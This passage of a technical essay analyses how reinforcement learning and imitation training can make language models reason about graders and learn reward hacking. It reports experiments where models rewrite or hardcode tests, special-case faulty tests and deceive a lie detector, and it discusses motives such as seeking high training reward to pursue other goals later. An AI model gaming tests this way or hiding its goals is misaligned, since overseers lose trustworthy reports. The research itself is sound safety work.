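### Competition between features

A concept can be active, informative and connected, and still be reinforced only slightly because another feature already makes the right action likely. Suppose a task feature, such as an understanding of what the code should do, raises the probability $p$ of the right action to 0.95. The average push on $w$ is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and 0.0475 when $p$ is 0.95. The push therefore falls from 0.05 to 0.0095, about a fifth of its earlier size. When $p$ is 0.99, it is about 0.002.

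GRPO weakens this effect because it divides by the standard deviation, which is small when nearly every attempt succeeds, so the rare failures count for more. In large groups, the push at a 95% success rate is about 44% of its original size instead of 19%. In small groups it is below 44%, because many of them contain no failure.

In image classifiers, competition between features can keep a network from learning some of them. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" for this effect. The experimenters made every dog picture brighter and every cat picture darker, then trained a network to tell cats from dogs. The network learned to use brightness alone. Whiskers and body shape were still in the pictures, but once brightness gave the right answer, there was hardly any gradient left to learn them from. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives an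 example in which a slight shift of the training points lets one feature separate the two classes, and the network then ignores the other feature.

A feature can win even if it isn't the intended one, as brightness did over whiskers. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) cites several studies in which simple shortcuts compete with more complicated rules. In a language model, competition protects against reinforcing grader-related concepts when the model can already do the task. On a problem the model usually fails, task features leave plenty of gradient to reinforce other features. A model that starts with a strong habit of guessing what the checker will accept could also succeed that way and learn less about the task.

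Wu and Tang varied the difficulty of their problems. On medium and hard problems, both models first tried to rewrite the tests and failed, because they wrote new tests that their own code couldn't pass. They then went back to honest attempts, and when those earned little, they returned to cheating with tests that only printed messages. Llama also returned to cheating on easy and medium problems, but Phi kept solving them honestly. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update, and both models returned to cheating sooner when the limit was lower.

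Learning one way to cheat can also keep a model from learning another. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained an 8-billion-weight model on an arithmetic game in which it had to return both its answer and the test for that answer. Without a penalty, it learned to substitute a test that always passes. When the researchers penalized that trick, the model stopped using it and instead, in about 26% of attempts, deleted the rule that each number may appear only once. Their own method allowed the trick during training but confined what the model learned from it to a removable set of weights. With this method, the other ways of cheating never developed, probably because they offered little extra reward when the first trick already worked.

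In these experiments, different actions compete, whereas the 95% calculation involves two features that point to the same action. The arithmetic is similar because in both cases the advantage of something new depends on how well the policy already performs.

### Value estimates and brain-like learners

Some learning systems can strengthen a concept's formation while it still has no influence on actions. One case is PPO when the policy and the value function share layers. Let the value function predict the reward as $v \cdot h$, using the same concept activity $h$ as the policy. Training it to reduce the squared error of its prediction changes $u$ by

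$$\Delta u = \alpha \, (r - v h) \, v \, x,$$

with no factor of $w$. If $v$ is 0.5, $h$ is 1 and the reward is 1, the prediction is too low by 0.5, and $u$ rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025 even though $w$ is zero. The network gets better at predicting reward, and the policy need not act on the prediction. The predictor can still make a difference later, because the update for $w$ is proportional to $h$, and value training has made $h$ larger.

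A network can predict reward without having a concept of reward. To predict whether a proof will pass, it needs features like "this step doesn't follow". Representing only the fact that the proof will be scored would help it predict no more than the average reward. This exception also doesn't apply to GRPO, which trains no value model.

In Steve Byrnes's account of brain-like learners, a learned value function evaluates thoughts and plans, and the learner pursues those with high value. When something turns out better than expected, whatever in the learner's thoughts predicted the reward gains value. Suppose someone eats a cake while thinking of both its taste and the reward signal in the brain. Both thoughts are fully active and start with a value of 0, the reward is 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. Under a simple error-correcting rule, each thought gains 0.1, even if only the thought of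 the taste led the person to reach for the cake. Since value guides what the person does next, the thought of the reward signal gains influence over later choices.

Competition applies here too, so the order of learning matters. If the taste already predicts the reward perfectly, no prediction error remains, and a person who then learns about the brain's reward signal attaches no value to it.

In PPO, the value function only helps to calculate the advantage, so it normally isn't used to choose the next token. But in a system that looks ahead and picks the action with the highest predicted value, the prediction of reward influences actions from the start.

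### Removing or adding a concept during imitation training

The update for $w$ has the concept's activity $h$ as a factor, so a concept kept at zero activity throughout training can't gain influence. Casademunt and colleagues did this in 2025 with concept ablation fine-tuning. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as removing the chosen directions from the residual stream in both the forward and backward passes. After training, the directions can be active again.

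Casademunt and colleagues used the method against emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, also becomes harmful in unrelated conversations. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), the method cut emergent misalignment about tenfold in the two models they tested, but people had to interpret each model's internal features by hand to choose what to remove. The models were trained by imitation, without reward.

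The result fits the formula, but a network may get around a block on particular features by using others. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) identified a small set of internal features that could cause misalignment when added to a normal model and reduce it when subtracted from a misaligned one. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to imitate bad advice on subjects like finance and health, and penalized any growth in those features. This cut emergent misalignment by up to 95%, while the model still learned to give the bad advice. The misalignment came back under much longer training, with signs that it now depended on other features or layers. Similarly, a network that couldn't represent the reward concept "the checker wants A" might come to rely on another feature that is active in the same contexts.

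In preventative steering, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, researchers add an unwanted trait's direction to the model's activations during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. This deliberately causes gradient starvation, because with the direction added, the model already produces the kind of text it is being trained to imitate, and the gradient is smaller.

In the two-weight policy, preventative steering reduces the push on $w$ only if the concept already influences the model's choices. Suppose the training text always contains action A, and steering adds 3 to $h$, raising it from 1 to 4. If the concept already has influence, with $w = 1$, the push on $w$ falls from about 0.027 to 0.007, because the steered policy is already 98% likely to choose A. If the concept has no influence, steering doesn't make A any more likely, and the push rises from 0.05 to 0.20 because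 $h$ is larger. Adding an active but unused concept during training should therefore make the model learn to use it faster, which is what preventative steering is meant to prevent. The published experiments mostly avoid this problem because researchers choose directions that already change the model's behavior.

The method works well in some imitation experiments. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, taught a model 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. Such training normally makes a model hallucinate more, since new facts look much like invented ones to it. They kept hallucination at its original level by adding the hallucination direction during training. The model answered 79% of questions about the new facts correctly, compared with 93% after ordinary fine-tuning.

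Results are weaker when the training text is full of the trait. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers, which raised these traits to between 89% and 100%. Even the strongest preventative steering left them at 28% to 95%. In one model, steering with the hallucination direction cut the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers from 72% to 4%, while hallucination stayed at 77%. A direction named after one concept can represent several, which makes it hard to tell which one an intervention has blocked.

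Riché and colleagues compared methods of both kinds in nine imitation set-ups. On average, preventative steering was better than removing the concept at suppressing the unwanted trait while keeping the wanted one. Their own method trains an add-on set of weights to produce the unwanted trait, keeps it attached and frozen during the main training, and then discards it. Attaching these weights lowered the model's initial error on the training text, which supports the explanation that such methods work by leaving less error for training to correct.

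### Removing or adding a concept during reinforcement learning

Wu and Tang tried removal with GRPO by taking away any positive activity along the shortcut direction while the model generated its rollouts. This lowered the rate of cheating after training from 99.9% to 72.3% in Phi and from 78.9% to 53.4% in Llama, a much smaller effect than concept ablation had in imitation training. They suggest that the model's weights could still change in ways that bypassed the blocked direction.

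The two-weight policy illustrates another possible reason. If researchers block a concept only while the model writes, they change which actions it samples, but the concept can still be active when the software computes the gradient. In that case $h$ is not zero in the update, and the concept can still gain influence. Concept ablation fine-tuning avoids this by removing the concept from the gradient computation as well. Wu and Tang also removed only the shortcut direction. Removing the evaluation awareness direction would have tested more directly whether models need to think about being scored in order to learn to cheat.

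*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* reports a much larger effect from constraining how a model processes the prompt. During reinforcement learning, the researchers penalized changes in the model's token predictions on the prompt but left its response free to change. Cheating stayed below 3% in three tasks where ordinary training produced rates of up to 100%. Swapping prompt activations between models could also transfer or reduce cheating. This suggests that reinforcement learning can change which concepts form when a model reads a task, as well as how the model uses them. In the two-weight policy, a change in which concepts form is a change in $u$, which can follow quickly once a concept has some influence.

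Ward and colleagues tested preventative steering with GRPO in their arithmetic game. They computed the direction from the difference between rollouts that cheated and rollouts that didn't, added it during training and removed it for testing. The model cheated less than one trained without intervention, but it still cheated, and it solved fewer problems than a model trained with their own method. In about 14% of attempts on one set of other programming tasks, the steered model replaced the tests with ones that always pass, compared with 26% without steering and 0.5% before reinforcement learning. On another set, it wrote the expected answers directly into its code about 35% of the time, no less often than the unsteered model (31%).

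Reinforcement learning poses a problem for this method that imitation doesn't. In imitation, the training text is fixed, so adding a direction changes only the size of the update. In reinforcement learning, the steered model also writes the rollouts. A model steered toward cheating therefore cheats more during training and has fewer honest solutions to learn from. Ward and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the methods they had compared with their own did better when they changed the game so that cheating was impossible on half of the problems.

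Steering can also be used to teach a behavior on purpose. In *VSPO*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated the rollouts in each GRPO group with different amounts of a direction for a wanted behavior, such as expressing confidence or explaining at an expert level. They added a reward bonus proportional to the amount, then applied the update to the unsteered model. That model took on the behavior, and its accuracy on mathematics and general knowledge questions held steady or improved. Without the direction, the tokens in a strongly steered rollout are less likely, so $1 - p$ is large and the weights change more. Preventative steering computes the update with the direction still in place, so those tokens are already likely and the weights change less.

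## Credit for reasoning about reward that is written out

The words in a chain of thought are sampled actions, so training updates them directly, whereas a concept inside the network can gain influence only through weights that connect it to an action. When a coding model writes "the tests probably check empty lists", the update applies the rollout's advantage to those words even if nothing later in the attempt depended on them. Whether the model makes a habit of such remarks depends on how these updates add up over many attempts.

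### The average push on a remark

Take a point in the chain of thought where the model might write the remark. Let $p$ be the probability that it does, given the text so far. Let $Q_1$ be the expected reward if the model writes the remark, and $Q_0$ the expected reward if it writes something else. As in the two-weight policy, the log-probability changes with the remark's score at the rate $1-p$ when the model writes the remark and $-p$ when it doesn't. Weighting each case by its probability and its reward gives the average push on the score:

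$$p\,(1-p)\,Q_1 + (1-p)(-p)\,Q_0 = p(1-p)(Q_1 - Q_0).$$

A baseline again makes no difference. The formula also holds for a full vocabulary, as long as $Q_0$ is the probability-weighted average over all the alternatives. A remark is several tokens long, but once the model has written "the tests probably", the rest is often predictable, so most of the update falls on the first few tokens.

Suppose the remark raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%. The push is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.016 if the model writes the remark one time in five, but only about 0.001 if it writes it one time in a hundred. A useful but rare remark therefore becomes more common only slowly at first. If the remark makes no difference to the reward, the push is zero however often the model writes it.

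The difference $Q_1 - Q_0$ is a causal effect. The text so far determines $p$, but a random draw determines whether the model writes the remark this time, much as a coin toss assigns patients to a drug or a placebo. Any average difference in reward after the draw therefore comes from the words themselves. A simple comparison of success rates could be misleading. Suppose a model tends to mention tests on problems that display them in the prompt, and these problems happen to be easy. Rollouts with the remark will then succeed more often than rollouts without it, even if the remark has no effect. On average, the policy gradient does not credit the remark for the problems being easier.

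The same reasoning applies when a rollout has already found the right method and is more likely to mention tests as a result. The rollout found the method before the remark about tests was sampled, so on average the remark gets no credit for the method.

The condition for reinforcing a written remark is therefore stricter than for a concept that is active but never written. The preceding text determines how active a hidden concept is, without random sampling, so the concept can gain influence merely by being active when the model takes the rewarded action. A written remark is reinforced in its own right only if writing it increases reward.

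This effect includes every consequence of writing the remark. The remark becomes context for later tokens, so mentioning empty lists may lead the model to handle them. It also counts toward any length limit, and a grader that reads the reasoning may react to it. We can call a remark idle if its total effect is zero, so that $Q_1 = Q_0$. An idle remark can still express a belief that affects the model's choices. If the model was going to handle empty lists anyway because of what it believed about the tests, writing the belief down adds no reward.

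### A group of eight

The formula describes an average, but training uses samples. Suppose GRPO samples eight rollouts for one problem. Four contain the remark and four don't, and $p$ is 0.5. Three of the four with the remark succeed, compared with one of the four without it.

| Rollouts | Succeed | Fail | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the remark | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| Without the remark | 1 | 3 | −2 |

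Half of the group succeeded, so the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Each success gets an advantage of +1 and each failure gets −1. The derivative is +0.5 for writing the remark and −0.5 for leaving it out, so the total push is 0.5 × 2 + (−0.5) × (−2) = 2, or 0.25 per rollout. The formula gives the same number if we put in the observed success rates, 0.75 and 0.25, and divide by the standard deviation.

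The remark is now more likely, and the calculation didn't depend on whether it helped. If it didn't help and every attempt had an even chance of success, attempts with the remark would still have at least two more successes than attempts without it in about 14% of such groups, and at least two fewer in another 14%. The remark's probability would stay the same in only 27% of groups.

Over many groups, luck partly cancels. With the learning rate of 0.1 from the earlier examples, and $p$ staying near 0.5, a hundred groups would typically move an idle remark's score up or down by about 0.19. A remark that raised the success rate by ten percentage points would gain about 0.5 over the same groups. Real effects eventually exceed those of luck, but small ones need a lot of data to do so, and nothing systematically lowers an idle remark's score after a lucky run.

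### Deliberation that shares its weights

A remark that doesn't affect the model's choices can also become more common because the weights that produce it also support useful behavior. For example, a model that learns to slow down and look for edge cases may start mentioning the tests more often because the two habits depend on some of the same weights.

In a simple example, a single weight adds equally to two scores, one for checking edge cases and one for making an idle remark about the grader. At first, the model checks edge cases 50% of the time and makes the remark 10% of the time. Checking edge cases raises its chance of success by 20 percentage points. After 200 average updates at the same learning rate, it checks edge cases 72% of the time and makes the remark 22% of the time. The remark contributed nothing to any of these updates. Training also did not push the two habits apart,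 because separating them would not have raised the reward.

Some training recipes counteract such growth. A length penalty slightly reduces the reward for every idle sentence, so $Q_1$ falls just below $Q_0$. A penalty for drifting from a reference model keeps all habits near their starting rates. Both penalties are weak if the shared habit brings a large reward.

This is consistent with the causal argument. The random draw ensures that the remark's own tokens get no undeserved credit on average, but sentences share the network's weights, so reinforcing other text can also make the remark more common. If remarks about the grader doubled in frequency, a developer could not conclude that those remarks had earned reward.

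### Training with random rewards

In 2025 several groups tested training in which a model's behavior had no effect on its reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, and gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random with equal probability. Since the reward did not depend on the text, $Q_1$ equaled $Q_0$ for every sentence the model could write. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, still rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points.

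Training also made a written habit more common. The model often wrote a Python program in its reasoning and then predicted its output, although it could not run code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained Python, and under random rewards the share eventually reached 95.6%. Answers with Python were right much more often, so the spread of this habit, which the reward had never favored, probably accounts for part of the gain. When Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose by 15 points.

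A reward decided by coin toss both rewards and penalizes a common habit more often than a rare one. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the expected advantage of any answer is zero.

Shao and colleagues proposed that clipping creates the bias. Its usual upper and lower limits are 1.2 and 0.8 times a token's original probability. The slides for *Spurious Rewards* give the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never stops the token from rising. But clipping can stop it from falling once it reaches 0.68. Random rewards would otherwise push probabilities up and down equally, so tokens that are already likely become more likely.

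To check this, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. They switched it off in the code, and in two other setups they changed the batch sizes so that the software took only one step per batch and clipping had no effect. None of these runs reproduced the rise in Python use and accuracy over 650 steps, although runs with different random seeds sometimes improved or got worse by chance. The abstract of their February 2026 revision gives clipping bias as the explanation, whereas the first version left the exact mechanism to future work.

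Oertell, Zhan and colleagues also blamed the algorithm in a 2025 note on the same puzzle. They compared four training methods on the same kind of model. RLOO and REBEL stay close to the true policy gradient, which is zero when rewards are random. The model's performance stayed flat under these two methods, but PPO and GRPO changed it considerably. GRPO improved the model with one random seed and made it worse with another.

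They then replaced the language model with a choice between two options that had the same average reward. GRPO drifted toward whichever option was more likely at the start, but REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient, did not. This setup is the closest published match to an idle remark, since the model gets the same reward whether or not it writes the remark. If the bias carries over to idle remarks, GRPO would make them more common when the model already writes them most of the time, and rarer when it seldom does.

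Later work disputes both the size of the gains and their cause. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, replicated the rise on MATH-500 but found that Qwen had probably seen the problems during pretraining. Given the first 60% of a problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, neither model could do this at all. The researchers then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. Training on these problems with correct rewards gave steady improvement, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain.

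Memorization would explain why accuracy could rise without any new skill, but not why an uninformative reward moves the model toward its memorized answers. Wu and colleagues don't rule out clipping as the reason.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reject clipping as the source of the gains. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the unclipped part of the signal was at least 17 times larger than the correction from clipping. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. They also saw gains outside the Qwen-Math family. A Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps without clipping, before its training collapsed.

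They find that clipping makes the model's choices more predictable, which would lead the model to make an already common remark almost every time. Even without clipping, their calculation for a choice between two options implies that random rewards tend to make the choice more one-sided, in a random direction, as long as the more likely option has a probability below about 0.82.

Chen and colleagues attribute the gains to the strength of the model. A random reward sometimes goes to a wrong answer and sometimes misses a right one, and they show that these errors do less damage when most of the answers are right. This explains why strong models train more steadily. It is less clear why strong models would improve, because in the paper's equations the average damage exactly cancels the signal that correct rewards would have supplied, so random rewards don't favor right answers on average.

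The question was still open in October 2026, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty graders. It notes that the competing studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

The growth of Python is more relevant to reasoning about graders than the accuracy scores are. Under random rewards, this visible habit rose from 65% to over 95% of Qwen's answers, even though it had no effect on the reward. But the model already had the habit. Shao and colleagues found that Llama models and OLMo2-7B wrote no Python before training and did not learn to under random rewards. Random rewards are also an extreme case. When the same Qwen model was trained on correct rewards, Python became more frequent at first, then declined as the model got better at reasoning in ordinary language. An informative reward can apparently reverse some of the increase that the bias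 produces.

### The perfect-labels experiment

A model can also learn to think about tests from training data that contains no cheating. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) tried to make a model cheat more by training it only on honest solutions.

The experimenters used simple programming problems that came with a few test cases, one of which was wrong. A problem might ask for the smallest of three numbers and include a test that lists 20 as the correct answer for 10, 20 and 0. The only way to pass every test is to special-case the wrong one, for example by adding a line that returns 20 for just those inputs. They counted any such solution as a hack.

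To produce the training data, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini a system prompt that told it to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them. The prompt added, "Otherwise, you won't be rewarded." Under this prompt the model hacked 28% of the time, as judged by another language model. The experimenters sampled ten attempts at each problem, kept one that wasn't a hack, and removed any hacks that remained. They also read through the data and found two or three hacks that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples, all with honest code.

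They then deleted the system prompt from the examples and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on them. They call this re-contextualization because the model trains on its answers in a different context than the one it wrote them in. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same answers with the system prompt left in.

On new problems of the same kind, the model trained without the system prompt hacked significantly more often than the original GPT-4o-mini, while the model trained with the prompt hacked less often. Re-contextualized training on honest answers produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on answers that were all hacks. One reader objected to this last comparison because the ordinary training kept the prompt that asked for hacks, so that model may have learned to hack on request rather than in general.

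The honest training examples contained clean code, but the reasoning before it often dwelt on the tests. Half of the examples mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one was wrong. In the problem about the smallest number, the model noticed the error and considered adding a special condition to get around it, but decided to "initially implement the correct logic first" and wrote an ordinary one-line solution. Most examples were milder than this. When a reader asked to see a random sample, the authors judged two of ten clearly suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent.

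Subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through seemingly unrelated text, could also explain the result. It works mainly between copies of the same base model, so the experimenters trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's examples. GPT-4o hacked more after this training, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a lot, hacked less. But all three hacked more than they did after training with the system prompt in place. The content of the reasoning therefore seems to matter, although the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini itself, where subliminal learning may have added to it.

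### Why imitation can strengthen an idle remark

The fine-tuning in this experiment was imitation. Every token of every kept example had a multiplier of 1, including the tokens of a plan to cheat that the model went on to drop. Suppose a share $q$ of the training examples contains a remark, and the model would write it with probability $p$ under the training prompt. The average push on the remark's score is

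$$q(1-p) - (1-q)\,p = q - p.$$

This formula does not include reward. The remark becomes more frequent if the examples contain it more often than the model would write it, regardless of why they do.

The mismatch between prompts breaks the link to reward; filtering by outcome alone would not. If a model samples answers, keeps the successful ones and imitates them under the same prompt, $q$ exceeds $p$ only when the remark helps an answer succeed. The push is then the same policy-gradient formula as before, divided by the overall success rate.

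In an invented example, the model writes about passing the tests 50% of the time under the encouraging prompt and 5% of the time under a neutral one. If the remark doesn't affect the answer, 80% of answers survive the filter with or without it. If the remark is harmful because it often leads to a hack, only 40% of the answers that contain it survive. The signs of the resulting effects matter more than their sizes.

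| Training method | Push on an idle remark | Push on a harmful remark |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, neutral prompt throughout | 0 | −0.02 |
| Imitation of surviving answers, encouraging prompt kept | 0 | −0.17 |
| Imitation of surviving answers, encouraging prompt removed | +0.45 | +0.28 |
| Advantages on all answers, encouraging prompt removed | 0 | −0.10 |

In the third row (re-contextualized training), the remark becomes more common even when the filter selects against it. The filter lowers the remark's share of the examples from 50% to 33%, which is still far above 5%.

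The last row uses the same sampled answers and the same change of prompt, but keeps the failures and multiplies each answer by its advantage (ignoring clipping and any correction for the changed prompt). Idle remarks then get no undeserved reinforcement on average, because their expected advantage is zero whichever prompt produced them. Imitation does reinforce them, because it has no negative multipliers to balance the positive ones.

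The experiment is good evidence that a model can acquire a habit of thinking about tests, and then act on it, even if the habit never earned any reward. It is much weaker evidence that the same would happen in on-policy reinforcement learning with an accurate grader, where the model generates and trains on its answers under the same prompt. In that setting, remarks that led to detected hacks would become less common. Azarbal and colleagues think that re-contextualization is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack. They worry more generally that if some training procedure makes a model reason more about hacking, the model may hack more, no matter how well the grader detects it.

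Re-contextualization is related to context distillation, in which developers have a model generate answers with extra instructions, then train it on those answers with the instructions removed. Developers have used context distillation to improve reasoning and as part of safety training. If the extra instructions describe how a grader scores answers, the model can learn to mention the grader even when the prompt doesn't.

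The same team later reversed the mismatch. In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025) generated answers under ordinary prompts, or prompts that discouraged misbehavior, and trained on them under more permissive prompts. In one test, GPT-4.1-mini imitated the answers that scored best on an easily gamed metric. Gaming increased when both stages used the same prompt, even if that prompt discouraged it. Gaming fell below its original level when only the training prompt invited the model to overfit to the evaluation criteria. This fits the formula, since answers written without the invitation contain less gaming than the model would produce with it, which puts $q$ below $p$.

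They also applied the change of prompt to GRPO, where it reduced deception by a model whose reward came partly from an unreliable lie detector. The formula $q - p$ is not correct for GRPO, and they later found that part of the benefit came from an interaction with clipping. They warn that the method could work less well with algorithms designed for on-policy data.

### Objections to the perfect-labels result

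Several readers offered other explanations for the original experiment. The simplest was that the data did contain hacks, which the language model judging it had missed. The authors replied that 146 examples were few enough to check by hand, and that they had searched the reasoning for words such as "incorrect" and "test" and checked the matches more closely. They had also seen the effect earlier in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked one of two programs, so no judge was needed.

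Another reader suspected that the choice of problems explained the effect. Hacking is awkward on some problems, so a model that talks about hacking but doesn't do it may be behaving about as badly as the problem allows. If filtering removes the problems where hacking is easy, the remaining examples show the model at its most inclined to hack. The reader gave an 80% chance that the effect would shrink by at least half if the experimenters kept exactly one honest answer per problem. The experimenters replied that they had already done this, so the data still included problems where hacking was easy.

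The reader made the same prediction for removing every example that stated an intention to pass the tests. The authors had not tried this, but they guessed that if the removal halved the mentions of tests, the effect would shrink by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models.

Some readers found the result unsurprising, because training a model on answers it wrote under a special prompt is a known way to make it behave as if the prompt were still there. Others answered that this training set had left out every example of the behavior the prompt asked for. One suggested that GPT-4o-mini could have learned the behavior through its reasoning. The model already wrote honest code most of the time, so training on the examples could change its reasoning much more than its answers. A model also tends to make its answer agree with its reasoning, so once it reasoned more about passing tests,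 it also wrote code aimed at passing them. This would also explain why the GPT-4.1 models improved, since they already hacked often and the honest answers were new to them.

The obvious test is to delete the reasoning and train on the code alone. If the explanation is right, most of the extra hacking should disappear. Several readers asked for this test, and the authors agreed it would be very informative but didn't report running it. They also warned that they had confirmed the effect only in this programming task and its multiple-choice variant.

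Turner, who had first suggested that perfect labels might not be enough, called the result a win for the view that reward reinforces earlier computations. He said that view led him to the experiment, though he had not predicted the outcome precisely. One reader distinguished two claims that this view conflates. The first is that training on a line of written reasoning makes the model more likely to reason that way, and the second is that it strengthens whatever hidden computation produced the words. The experiment tests the first claim. The reader pointed out that the gradient follows whatever change most easily makes the same tokens more likely, which could strengthen a different computation from the one that wrote them.

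The reader's distinction is consistent with the two-weight calculation, where the first update strengthened a connection that had not affected the choice. The 146 examples also fit poorly with Turner's reading. In his pizza story, thoughts grow stronger because they led to the reward, but the thoughts about special-casing in these examples led, if anywhere, toward answers that the filter removed. Another reader described the result as a behavior that doesn't help earn reward but that the model learns "as a reflex anyway".

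## When thinking about the grader earns more reward

Training makes a remark about the grader more common if writing it raises the expected reward. The strength of this effect is $p(1-p)(Q_1 - Q_0)$, where $p$ is the probability of the remark and $Q_1$ and $Q_0$ are the expected rewards with and without it. Whether the remark raises the reward depends on the task. The model is already thinking about the problem, so thinking about the grader earns more reward only when it adds something useful that the problem doesn't provide.

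### Four kinds of task

Suppose a prompt asks for the sum of the prime numbers below 50, and a program compares the model's answer with the correct one, 328. To predict which answer the program will accept, the model has to add up the primes, which already gives it the answer. So $Q_1$ equals $Q_0$, or is slightly lower if the developers penalize length. Thinking about the program might prompt the model to check its sum, but so might thinking that long sums often go wrong.

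A prompt may ask for a function that averages a list, without mentioning empty lists. The function could return zero or raise an error for an empty list, but the hidden tests accept only one of these, and knowing what an average is doesn't reveal which. A model that guesses passes half the time, while one that knows what such tests usually expect might pass 80% of the time, a gain of 30 percentage points. It could gain as much by considering what the user would want, if the tests reflect that. Thinking about the grader earns more reward than thinking about the user only when the grader rewards something other than what the user wants, such as when a reward model gives higher scores to long, flattering answers and the user asked for a short one.

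Tests can also contradict the instructions, as in the perfect-labels problem where a test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. A model that attends only to the instructions returns 0 and fails this test every time. To pass, it has to consider that the test expects 20, but it doesn't need to think about reward. Turner, who posts online as TurnTrout, commented on one study of reward hacking that the model was optimizing for things like passing the tests, and that it hadn't started out wanting reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly classes a fixed habit of hardcoding answers to faulty tests as reward hacking, and distinguishes it from a desire for reward or influence.

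Finally, if a task is too hard for the model to solve honestly, honest attempts earn nothing, while anything that fools the grader earns the full reward. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) describes a mix of easy and impossible tasks. Honest attempts succeed on 80% of them and a hack always works, so honesty earns 0.8 on average and hacking earns 1.

Suppose a model starts out making an honest, competent attempt 30% of the time, hacking 1% of the time, and failing the rest of the time. If an honest attempt earns a reward of 0.8, a hack earns 1, and a failure earns 0, the average reward is 0.25. In Geodesic's model, the push on each kind of attempt is its probability times the amount by which its reward beats the average. The push is 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.165 for honest attempts and 0.01 × 0.75 = 0.0075 for hacks, so honest attempts get 22 times the push even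 though a hack earns more reward.

Much later, the model might be honest 95% of the time and hack 5% of the time. The average reward is then 0.81, which is more than an honest attempt earns. The push on honesty is −0.0095 and the push on hacking is +0.0095. A favorable start delays the hack in this model, but enough training brings it back. When Geodesic simulated small batches instead of average updates, some runs happened to sample a hack early and learned it, even from starting points where the average update would have kept them honest for the whole run.

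On impossible tasks, thinking about the grader mainly helps a model find a hack. A model that reasons about how the grader works can look for a weakness, while one that reasons only about the problem can find one only by chance. Once the model has a hack that works on every task, it can repeat it without thinking about the grader again.

### The behavioral selection model

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model, a general way to predict which of these ways of thinking will spread. It treats an AI's decisions as the combined result of many cognitive patterns, which are internal computations that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence to the extent that the behavior it causes leads training to strengthen it.

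To apply this, they draw a diagram of causes and effects. In their example, a coding agent's reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model, and reward determines which patterns still have influence when the developers deploy the agent. They then place a possible motive on the diagram and ask whether acting on it would raise the agent's reward. An agent that wanted to pass the tests would earn a high reward, but it could earn more by also raising its score from the reward model.

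Whether training reinforces a desire for reward can depend on what the agent is able to do. An agent might want a high number in the log file where the software records its rewards. If it edits the log, the reward used in training stays the same, so training doesn't reinforce the desire. But if it can't reach the log and passes more tests instead, the logged number and the training reward both rise, and the desire is reinforced.

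Several very different motives can all earn the highest reward. An agent might pursue reward itself, seek high reward in training so that it can pursue some other goal later, or have a separate habit for each kind of task. The motive that the developers intended, such as following the user's instructions, earns less reward wherever the grader penalizes the resulting behavior.

Mallen and Shlegeris give a reason to expect training to favor general motives over collections of habits. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has no habit that fits. If it knows what would earn reward there and acts on that knowledge, the update strengthens whatever made it do so. Each new environment therefore strengthens the general motive again, while a habit is strengthened only where it applies. They also note that this argument is weaker if developers use only a few kinds of grader, because a few habits may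 then cover them all.

Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect training to always find the behavior that earns the most reward. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without learning hacks that would have earned reward, because they never tried them. Mallen and Shlegeris compare their theoretical model to Bayesian inference, with the starting habits as the prior and reward as the evidence.

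Reward can also change what an agent believes rather than what it wants. If an agent loses reward for refusing to hardcode the answer to a faulty test, it may come to believe that its developers want hardcoded answers. It would then stop hardcoding answers if someone convinced it otherwise, but an agent that wanted to pass the tests would continue.

In 2026, Mallen added that the original account had left out reflection. Capable systems may deliberate about what they want, and he thinks this deliberation could turn out to be the main source of their motives. He considers the model most useful for the short to medium term.

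### Turner's reply to the selection argument

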